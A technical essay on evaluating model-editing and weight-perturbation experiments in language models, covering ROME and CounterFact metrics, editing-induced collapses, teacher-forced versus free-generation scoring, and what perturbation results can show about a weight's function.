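A deliberate edit should change some outputs and leave the rest alone. A large departure from the original model is therefore a success only on the prompts the editor meant to change, and is a failure elsewhere, so no single severity figure can describe the result. Measuring stability alone is not enough either, because an edit that changes nothing would score perfectly. By contrast, researchers who zero a super weight have no particular output in mind, so they can report the result as a fall in accuracy or a rise in perplexity.

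Most of this research concerns facts. Its aim is to correct what a model states about one subject without the cost of retraining.

### How ROME writes a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In one example, the edit changes where the model places the Space Needle, from Seattle to Paris. ROME treats the down matrix W of a middle layer as a memory that maps an input vector, the key k, to an output vector, the value Wk. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.

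To find the key for "Space Needle", ROME places the name after 50 short random texts and averages the hidden-unit values at the name's last token. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the feed-forward block's output at that token. The search also penalizes KL divergence from the original predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model's general idea of the subject changes little. Finally, ROME adds this matrix to W:

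Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here k\* is the averaged key, and C summarizes how keys vary in Wikipedia text. Multiplying Δ by k\* gives v\* − Wk\*, so the edited matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by this same vector multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*). This ratio is 1 for the Space Needle's averaged key and should be close to zero for the keys of unrelated subjects. The edit can alter every weight in the matrix, though most change only slightly. A successful edit may not show that the fact was stored in this matrix.

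### Success, paraphrases and neighbours

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts for testing edits. A typical record has one prompt for the fact being edited, two paraphrases of it, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is true and should remain. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the original prompt. The paraphrase score applies the same test to the paraphrases. The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbouring prompts on which the old answer is still more probable than the new one. Later papers usually call these three properties reliability, generalization and locality, and often compute them differently.

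Suppose an edit of the Space Needle gives these probabilities:

| Prompts | "Paris" | "Seattle" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 0.62 | 0.05 | success |
| First paraphrase | 0.30 | 0.20 | success |
| Second paraphrase | 0.08 | 0.25 | failure |
| Seven other Seattle landmarks | 0.01 | 0.60 | stable |
| An eighth landmark | 0.01 | 0.02 | stable |
| Two more landmarks | 0.30 | 0.20 | changed |

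Efficacy is 100%, the paraphrase score 50% and the neighbourhood score 80%. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 70.6%. The eighth landmark counts as stable even if "Seattle" had a probability of 0.60 before the edit, because the test only compares the probabilities of two answers. A model that now gives "the" a higher probability than either city could still pass.

On GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues found these scores in percent:

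| | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The two kinds of fine-tuning have almost the same overall score, but one wrongly spreads the new answer to neighbouring subjects, while the other often fails to produce it when the prompt is reworded. ROME scores 75.4% on neighbouring subjects, 2.7 points below the unedited model's 78.1%.

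The stability score depends heavily on which prompts count as unrelated. zsRE, an older set of question-answer pairs, draws its unrelated prompts from a wide range of facts. Every editor scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on these prompts, and the unedited model scored 24.2%. Meng and colleagues conclude that this score is not a sensitive measure of damage, since an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects. Their automatic measure of fluency, which falls when text becomes repetitive, gave ROME and limited fine-tuning almost equal scores, but 15 volunteers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

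### Single edits that wreck a model

All these scores are averages over thousands of edits, so they can hide a rare edit that badly damages the model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for such edits in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model and measured perplexity on 50 sentences, counting anything above 1,000 as a collapse. They tested four main editing methods on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

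Only ROME caused collapses, and only on CounterFact. GPT-2 XL collapsed in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama2-7b in 21, which is between 0.1% and 0.4% of the edits to each model. In the worst case for GPT-2 XL, perplexity rose from 68 to about 180,000, accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 44.6% to zero, and accuracy on PIQA fell from 70.8% to 52.7%, close to chance.

Locality, the usual stability score, could miss such a collapse. After an edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score but a perplexity of 6,275. After another that changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, locality was zero, yet perplexity and PIQA accuracy were almost the same as before. These are two selected cases, and a locality score for one edit rests on few prompts, but they show why a handful of unrelated questions can't measure an edit's effect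 on the whole model. Yang and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues to measure stability by KL divergence over the full next-token distribution, which would at least register the eighth landmark in the example above.

Yang and colleagues instead recommend using perplexity as a quick warning, because running benchmarks after every edit takes too long. They made 23 edited versions of each model, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000, and found that task scores generally fell as perplexity rose. A range this wide makes a strong correlation likely, and they propose perplexity only for detecting drastic changes.

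In the paper's own results, the perplexity threshold of 1,000 missed a large loss of ability. After 107 consecutive ordinary edits with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that alters several layers, Llama2-7b's perplexity had risen only from 37 to 100. Its PIQA accuracy fell from 78.5% to 70.7%, but its score on Natural Questions, where it has to write the answer itself, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. The paper describes this model's capabilities as preserved, which is hard to reconcile with the Natural Questions score. A rise of almost 1 in log-perplexity is large for edits meant to leave predictions on general text unchanged, so a warning based on the change from the original model would have worked better than a fixed limit.

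### A fault in the code

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that many of the collapses came from a programming error in ROME's released code. The published formula uses the averaged key throughout, but the code used the key from the bare prompt in two places, one of them the denominator.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently reached the same explanation and showed why it mattered only for some facts. In almost all the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was the first token of the prompt, where the bare key is very different from the averaged one. For GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in these cases and 9.60 in normal ones, so the code added a far larger matrix than intended. In the 21 cases in Llama2-7b, the subjects instead ended in a full stop, a pattern they do not explain.

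Using the averaged key everywhere reduced the worst perplexity for GPT-2 XL's harmful edits from 26,085 to 71, but only 5% of those edits then succeeded on the bare prompt, with no text before it. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the prompt, all of them succeeded, though only 17% carried over to paraphrases.

The standard scores barely showed the error. In 5,000 separate edits of GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues' corrected code scored 89.18 overall and the original code 89.35. At the collapse rate found earlier, about 18 of those edits would have made the model collapse. The difference became obvious only when they made 5,000 edits to one copy of GPT-J, where a single bad edit spoils the edits that follow. The corrected code then scored 80.20 and the original 57.53.

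Even with the corrected method, harm from successive edits accumulated. Efficacy stayed at 97.9%, but the neighbourhood score was 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when each edit had its own copy of the model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks also declines after many edits.

### Lost general abilities

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarization and sentiment analysis. They used four editing methods on GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. Scores fluctuated and tended to fall as ROME edits accumulated. They usually fell as the batch size grew for MEND and MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once.

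A single edit with KN, a method that adjusts selected neurons, brought the first Llama model's scores close to zero on every task. On tasks with only two possible labels, random guessing would score far higher, which suggests that the model no longer produced readable labels. The scores therefore don't show how the edit affected each ability separately. Gu and colleagues' conclusion that language models are not robust to changes in even a small share of their weights is too general, since quantization alters nearly every weight and does much less harm.

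The paper that introduced RECT attributes the damage that editing does to a model's performance on other tasks to excessive changes in the weights. One ROME edit changed 20% of the entries in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix by more than 7.7% of their original value, and 15 edits changed 73% of them by more than that. RECT keeps the 40% of an edit's changes that are largest relative to the original weights and discards the rest. It retained more than 94% of the edits' reliability and generalization and reduced the harm on most tasks, though not clearly on sentiment analysis. The paper leaves open whether RECT works for larger numbers of edits.

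### When the model has to answer freely

The measured success of an edit also depends on how the test obtains the answer. Many editing studies use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the target answer after being given the correct tokens before it. These studies stop at the length of the target and count the share of matching tokens. Suppose the target has four tokens and the model gets the first one wrong. The test then supplies the correct first token, so the model may predict the other three correctly and score 75%, although on its own it would have given a different answer.

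Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this procedure with ordinary question answering. They edited three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to correct the models' wrong answers, one edit at a time. In the stricter test, the model received instructions and wrote until it stopped naturally, and another language model marked its whole answer. Average success across six methods fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. GRACE and WISE, which add a separate memory instead of altering the original weights, did especially badly. Without those two methods, the average fell from 94.3% to 56.4%.

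A controlled test with Llama-3-8b and 3,000 questions separated the causes. The table shows the percentage success rates of a corrected version of ROME and a form of fine-tuning.

| How the answer was obtained and scored | ROME, bare question | ROME, with instructions | Fine-tuning, bare question | Fine-tuning, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, matching tokens | 98.5 | 93.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
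| Free generation to the target's length, matching tokens | 96.7 | 85.1 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
| Free generation to the target's length, marked by a model | 95.4 | 78.3 | 100.0 | 75.1 |
| Free generation to a normal stop, marked by a model | 47.8 | 55.6 | 20.2 | 52.8 |

Letting the model continue past the target's length lowers ROME's score by 47.6 points on the bare question and 22.7 with instructions. Removing teacher forcing, the fault emphasized in the paper's abstract, lowers it by only 1.8 and 7.9 points. The two faults usually occur together because teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer.

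Much of the apparent failure therefore comes from what the model writes after the right answer. One edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. The edit put the fact into the model, but the reply would be of little use. Unedited models can also ramble, so a good baseline would be how often the original model rambles after a correct answer.

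Repeated editing produced much worse results. After 1,000 edits to one copy of the model, average success in the stricter test was 9.3%. The paper's detailed results show that this average includes fine-tuning, although the paper says it doesn't. Without fine-tuning, the average is about 2.8%. Success and stability need separate scores because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. GRACE, for example, left every unrelated answer unchanged but got only about 2% of the edited questions right.

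ROME's success rate was 0.1%, which seems incompatible with the 97.9% efficacy that Gupta and colleagues found after 5,000 edits. Free generation explains only part of the gap, because ROME scored just 3% to 11% here even under teacher forcing. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the new answers led the old by an average of 72 percentage points, so the high efficacy was not merely one improbable answer beating another. The two studies used different models and facts, and those differences, or how each group ran the method, probably explain more of the gap than the scoring does.

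### Newer editors and newer judges

Several later methods try to protect the rest of the model by restricting the edit. AlphaEdit (2025) collects keys for knowledge that should stay the same and allows only changes that give zero when multiplied by those keys. In theory, any number of edits would leave the protected outputs intact. *BetaEdit* (2026) tested this with 2,000 successive edits to a Llama 3 model and found that the disturbance to protected outputs grew steadily, often exceeding the disturbance caused by MEMIT, an older method. The protection is only approximate because it relies on a finite sample of keys, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains.

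*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) removes the parts of an edit that interfere with a matrix's dominant directions, and reports that this preserves general abilities through many edits. *CrispEdit* (2026) limits its edits to directions of low curvature, where a small change should affect the loss least.

Evaluation has changed more slowly. *EtCon* (2025) and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) adopt free generation, but *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) finds that teacher forcing is still widely used. It also criticizes the alternatives, because exact matching rejects correct synonyms and a judging model may be biased when the target has fewer than five tokens and the answer runs to 512.

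Judges can also follow different rules. *CrispEdit* instructs its judge to accept an answer that contains all the important information and contradicts none of it, so an answer that keeps repeating Röntgen's name might pass. Reading the full answer catches one failure that a short cut-off would miss. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), an edited model begins with the new fact, then retracts it and answers from the old one, and the judge gave that answer zero out of five for factuality.

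### Comparing answers in pairs

An edit meant to improve a general skill has no single target answer, and its gain may be small compared with the variation between runs. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* therefore uses a paired test, in which both the original and edited models answer each mathematics problem several times, with the same random seeds. For each problem i, dᵢ is the edited model's share of correct answers minus the original's. If the original solves a problem in three of eight attempts and the edited model in five, dᵢ is 0.25. The estimated gain is the mean of dᵢ over m problems, and its standard error is √(Σ(dᵢ − mean)²/(m(m − 1))).

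The calculation treats each problem as one observation because repeated answers to the same problem aren't independent. The extra precision probably comes mostly from pairing answers by problem rather than from the shared seed, because the random draws no longer match once the two answers diverge.

In the main test, the 27-billion-parameter model answered each of 490 problems eight times. It had not seen these problems while editing its own weights. The model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew its edit in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. Both gains had p-values below 0.00001, so they would remain significant after a correction for eight attempts. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, although the study describes accuracy as only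 rising over the sessions.

An earlier session shows why edits need to be tested on unseen problems. Its edit gained 7.3 points on practice problems that the model had used to find the edit, but only 1.1 points on unseen problems. The token limit was four times higher in the test on unseen problems, which may explain part of the difference, because many of the original model's errors were answers that ran out of tokens.

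The edit that raised accuracy by 6.6 points added 0.5 to one kind of bias throughout the model's linear-attention layers, which looks more like adjusting a setting than correcting faulty mathematics. The gain is real under the stated limit, but the edit also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so some of the gain may come from finishing more often rather than reasoning better. Running the same paired test on unrelated tasks and measuring KL divergence on ordinary text could show what else the edit changed.

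Paired answers can also test the parts of an edit. In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of a down matrix with strong noise, which reduced accuracy to zero. The model tried to repair the damage by capping extreme weights in that matrix and 19 others. Accuracy on 200 unseen problems recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Capping only the damaged matrix brought it to 55.0%, so capping the other 19 had lowered accuracy by 22 points, even though the repair as a whole clearly succeeded.

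## When does a measured effect show what a weight does?

If zeroing a weight makes a model worse at arithmetic, that doesn't prove that the weight serves arithmetic, meaning that the trained model relies on it to get sums right. The harm might not be specific to arithmetic, or it might come from something the perturbation added rather than from what it removed. A change in the output also doesn't show that the weight's normal contribution was useful. Conversely, a weight can serve arithmetic even if removing it does no measurable harm.

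### General damage

Suppose a model gives the right answer a higher log-probability than the next most likely answer, by 0.5 nats on every arithmetic question and by 3 nats on every geography question. A perturbation that reduces every margin by 1 nat makes all the arithmetic answers wrong and none of the geography answers, although it reduced the margins equally in both subjects. An unrelated task is therefore a weak control if it is easier.

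A better control perturbs the same number of random weights, of the same size and from the same matrix. If the chosen weights were an ordinary set, there would be a 1 in 100 chance that perturbing them would harm arithmetic, relative to geography, more than perturbing any of 99 random sets. Weights of the same size can still cause different amounts of damage when perturbed, as the super weights show, so a researcher can also look for control perturbations that cause the same KL divergence on ordinary text. If those harm arithmetic just as much, the original result probably reflects general damage.

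Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they interpret the effects of brain damage. They look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion harms task A but not task B and another harms B but not A. A difference in difficulty between the tasks can't explain this pattern. In the example, no uniform narrowing of the margins could reverse the geography answers without changing the arithmetic ones.

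Hu and colleagues found a double dissociation in Zephyr, where altering columns in layer 30 disrupted prose but not the law quiz, and other alterations did the reverse. This is evidence that damage doesn't fall on a single scale, but it doesn't show that the model has separate weights for prose and for law. For example, one alteration might favour a few opening words while another suppresses the answer letters. With about 3.4 million altered copies per task, some would also show a double dissociation by chance, so the selected alterations need a second test on new prompts and questions.

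### What the perturbation adds

Setting weights to extreme values, as Hu and colleagues did, can give later layers input vectors unlike any they received in training. Any failure then shows how the model responds to unusual inputs, not what the weights did before they were changed.

Zero can be an unnatural value as well. If a weight adds about 5 to an output on every input, later layers may depend on that constant, and removing it could harm every task even though it carries no information about the text. Replacing the contribution with its average would keep the constant and remove only the variation. If the harm then disappears, the model needed the constant and not the variation.

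Testing several sizes of perturbation also helps show what a weight does. Harm that grows steadily as the weight shrinks towards zero is more likely to come from losing the weight's contribution than harm that appears only at extreme values. But if a small change does no harm, that is little evidence that the weight is unimportant, since Llama-7B still worked when a super weight was halved but not when it was removed.

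### Weights that have an effect but do harm

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured separately how much a weight affects the output and whether the effect is useful. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and studied its roughly 331 million "virtual weights". These are computed by multiplying the stored matrices, and each gives the direct effect of one unit on another, such as the effect of the current token on the logit of a possible next token.

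A virtual weight's effectiveness is the KL divergence caused by removing it, estimated as half the variance of the logit changes and averaged over the training text. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is removed. Unlike effectiveness, helpfulness can be negative.

The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" makes the model more likely to predict "utions" as the next token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this weight has on the output makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues attribute such "interference weights" to compression. The connections among thousands of tokens and features all pass through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide, so they can't each be set independently.

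This weight does very little because other parts of the model override it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the strongest weights from the same token. The result for a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words is a bigger problem for inferring usefulness from effect, because harmful weights were mixed with helpful ones even among the more effective weights.

In a sample of 1,111 virtual weights of all kinds, the ones with the very largest effects were all helpful. The most effective helpful weight of each kind was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In this model, a very large effect was therefore good evidence that a weight was helpful. A moderate effect was not, because helpful and harmful weights were mixed at that level.

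The finding may not carry over directly to experiments on stored weights. Changing one stored number alters many virtual weights at once, so no edit to the original matrices can remove just one virtual weight. But the distinction still applies. Losing a harmful weight would show up as a change in a distance measure and might show up as an improvement in a capability score.

### Where to draw the line

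Researchers often turn a graded effect into a category, such as "important" or "severely disrupted". Turner and colleagues found no natural cutoff for such categories, because effectiveness varied over ten orders of magnitude without a gap between effective and ineffective weights. Removing the least effective 45% of virtual weights raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, removing 70% raised it by 0.011, and removing 85% raised it by 0.070.

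The number of weights that count as useful depends heavily on how much of the total helpfulness they must account for. By one estimate, 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but it takes 13.6% to account for 99%.

A threshold can also make a weight look more specialized than it is. If a perturbation lowers arithmetic accuracy by 11 points and grammar accuracy by 9, a researcher using a 10-point threshold would label the weight as involved in arithmetic but not grammar. The researcher should test the two-point difference itself, which might be well within sampling error.

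### Backups and cancellation

Suppose two weights each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, which leads its rival by 3. Removing either weight leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays the same. Removing both makes the rival win by 1. If we changed one weight at a time and counted how often the answer changed, we would conclude that neither weight matters. A distance measure would detect the narrower margin, but it could also miss the effect if a later layer compensated for the removal.

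Cancellation produces the opposite error. In Turner and colleagues' model, information about a token's position reaches one feature by two routes, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum. Removing one route would make the feature depend on position, which it hardly does in the intact model. That effect would be real but a poor guide to what the two routes do together.

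### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

Editors such as ROME raise a related problem, because changing a fact by editing a particular matrix seems to show that the matrix stored the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 facts that the model completed correctly.

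Hase and colleagues used Causal Tracing to locate each fact, the method that had guided ROME's choice of layer. It adds noise to the subject of a prompt to lower the probability of the correct answer, then copies internal vectors from a run without noise into the noisy run. In one example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" as the Space Needle's city from 0.923 to 0.001. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that the copied vectors restore. Hase and colleagues copied the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time.

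They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. Their rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible. An edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.95 would score 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. A positive correlation would be expected if editing worked best where the fact was stored. The table shows how much of the variance in the rewrite score each factor explained.

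| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

These figures make the result look a little stronger than it is. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% everywhere except the last layer, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Failure at the last layer probably accounts for much of the 0.947. The wider tests are more convincing because they covered four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing or strengthening a known fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy prompt, a task that closely resembles the tracing procedure.

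Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in other layers. They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this explanation, and they note that it is surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model. Causal Tracing shows where activations carry the information, so it doesn't directly test where weights store it. The study therefore doesn't establish where the facts were stored. It does show that successfully changing a behaviour by editing a weight is weak evidence that the unedited model used that weight to produce the behaviour.

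### Picture naming and aphasia

Yang and colleagues compared the picture-naming errors of a perturbed LLaVA model with those of 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke, using the same 175 pictures. They sorted responses into eight types, including semantic errors ("dog" for "cat"), formal errors ("mat" for "cat") and neologisms, which are invented words unrelated in sound to the target.

LLaVA chooses among tokens but has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that correct answers and three types of error would occur on the same pictures in the model and the patients, but that formal errors and neologisms would not. They made no prediction about the other two types.

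The predictions held in the main analysis. The rank correlation across pictures was 0.50 for correct answers and 0.32 to 0.44 for the three error types expected to match. It was 0.11 for formal errors and 0.08 for neologisms, neither distinguishable from zero. The two open types, failures to respond and nonwords that resemble the target, had correlations of 0.42 and 0.35.

The noise design includes some of the controls described above. Yang and colleagues perturbed one layer at a time, changed between 10% and 100% of its hidden units at ten noise levels, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds. They argue that noise is easy to increase gradually, keeps the weights' statistical structure, and is less likely than zeroing activations to cause sudden collapse.

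The noise is large, though: the random multipliers average one but have a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.0. Even at 1.1, the noise reverses the sign of about 18% of the affected weights and increases their root-mean-square size by about half. The mildest settings are mild largely because they affect few units. Some of the errors may therefore come from large new signals, whereas the comparison with patients assumes they come from weakened connections.

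Yang and colleagues also chose to measure the output probabilities at the first forward pass, when the distribution depends only on the picture, the prompt and the perturbed weights. Later distributions also depend on the tokens already produced. After "micro", for example, a damaged model might still assign "scope" a probability near 1, so a later measurement would overstate the model's confidence about the picture. However, the paper is inconsistent about which tokens it included. The main text describes using the full vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, but the supplement describes using only the ten most probable, which would miss how probability spreads over the rest.

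The match in correct answers need not mean that the model and the patients share a processing stage. Some pictures are harder to name, so almost any damage may affect them first. When failures to respond are excluded, the patients' most common error on a picture never matched the model's. On 36 pictures the patients' most common error was a nonword, while the model most often gave no response. Some differences were visual rather than linguistic. For example, patients named a picture of a ball correctly 63% of the time, and the model 4%.

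The evidence for a particular "semantic" layer is weaker still. The correlation for correct answers peaked at 0.53 when layer 22 was damaged, but it was at least 0.47 for damage to any layer from 19 to 33. The correlation for formal errors reached 0.27 in its best layer. The paper describes that correlation as flat throughout, yet it reports correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 for correct answers in four other models as alignment.

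The most serious problem is in the supplement. When Yang and colleagues ran the same LLaVA model through a second software pipeline, only one or two of the eight types matched the patients, instead of six. The contrast between error types may therefore depend on implementation details, and it needs to be replicated before it can support a claim about the model or about people.

### Parameter decomposition

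All of these experiments test units that the researcher chose in advance, such as a weight, a block or a layer. But a model may spread one piece of knowledge over many weights, each of which also does other things. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that a single direction in the space of all the weights implements this knowledge, even if it involves neurons in several layers. Removing the weights' component along that direction should change the output when the model uses the fact and not otherwise.

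Parameter decomposition searches for such components. They must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, define a component's importance by how far it can shrink without changing the output. They write each weight matrix as a sum of components, W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. For a given input, each component has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies every component by a random number between its g and 1, and the output has to stay close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence in a language model. A component with g = 0 can shrink by any amount, one with g = 0.7 can shrink by up to 30%, and one with g = 1 can't shrink. A small network learns to predict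 g, and a penalty pushes g down.

If one piece adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. Under this definition, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts both as important. When two pieces back each other up, so that either is enough on its own, they can't both have g = 0, because removing both would change the output. But the requirement doesn't determine which of them should get the credit.

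The 2026 study applied a stronger version of the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. This version shrinks pieces at random and also searches for the combination of shrinkages that does the most damage. The study found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.84 with random shrinking and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important pieces kept, depending on the cutoff value of g for counting a piece as important.

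The worst-case tests were less successful. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the KL divergence from the original was 0.83 nats, several times what is typical of 4-bit rounding, and after 160 steps it was 25 nats. Pieces that the method marks as unimportant can therefore still severely disrupt the output when combined. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches is not necessarily desirable, and they describe accurate reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for finding the model's real mechanisms.

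The approach assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. If the network did, there would be no separable parts to find. The approach also treats zero as the natural value for an absent piece, and it can test importance only on the kinds of text it samples. Because it measures importance by distance from the original output, a piece that pushes the model towards a wrong token counts as much as one that pushes it towards the right one. Turner and colleagues expect the connections between such pieces to show interference too.

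The components can also depend on the method's settings. In a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 hidden units, Braun and colleagues' method split the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. Its 2025 successor found one large component instead, and the paper introducing it attributes the earlier result to a badly chosen setting. But the newer method also produces roughly one component per function if its penalty on importance is too high. In the toy network, theory and a cleaner reconstruction could be used to decide between the two answers. The choice would be harder to check in a full language model.

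### Two meanings of "function"

The argument for capability scores is that not every effect is a function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. Training adjusts weights to lower the loss, so it seems reasonable to look for a weight's function in how it helps lower the loss or get answers right. On this view, the connection from "IN" to "utions" has no function, although it does have an effect.

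Gains and losses can cancel out in a score. Turner and colleagues found that a single virtual weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so a weight with an average helpfulness of zero may still do something. A weight that serves a skill no benchmark tests would also appear to have no function.

The case for output distance is that an account of how a model works should cover its mistakes as well as its successes. Someone who wants to predict what the model will write needs to know about any harmful weight that affects the output. But output distance ignores meaning, so it doesn't distinguish a rewording from a lost ability.

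Neither kind of number shows what a weight does without a closer look at the inputs. One feature in Turner and colleagues' model responds to line breaks in computer code, yet the direct weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. Some of the most effective and helpful weights into the feature are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Turner and colleagues compared positions where the feature was active with positions where it wasn't. They found that attention supplies similar evidence of code at line breaks and at other whitespace, and that the negative weights keep the feature from responding to ordinary spaces.
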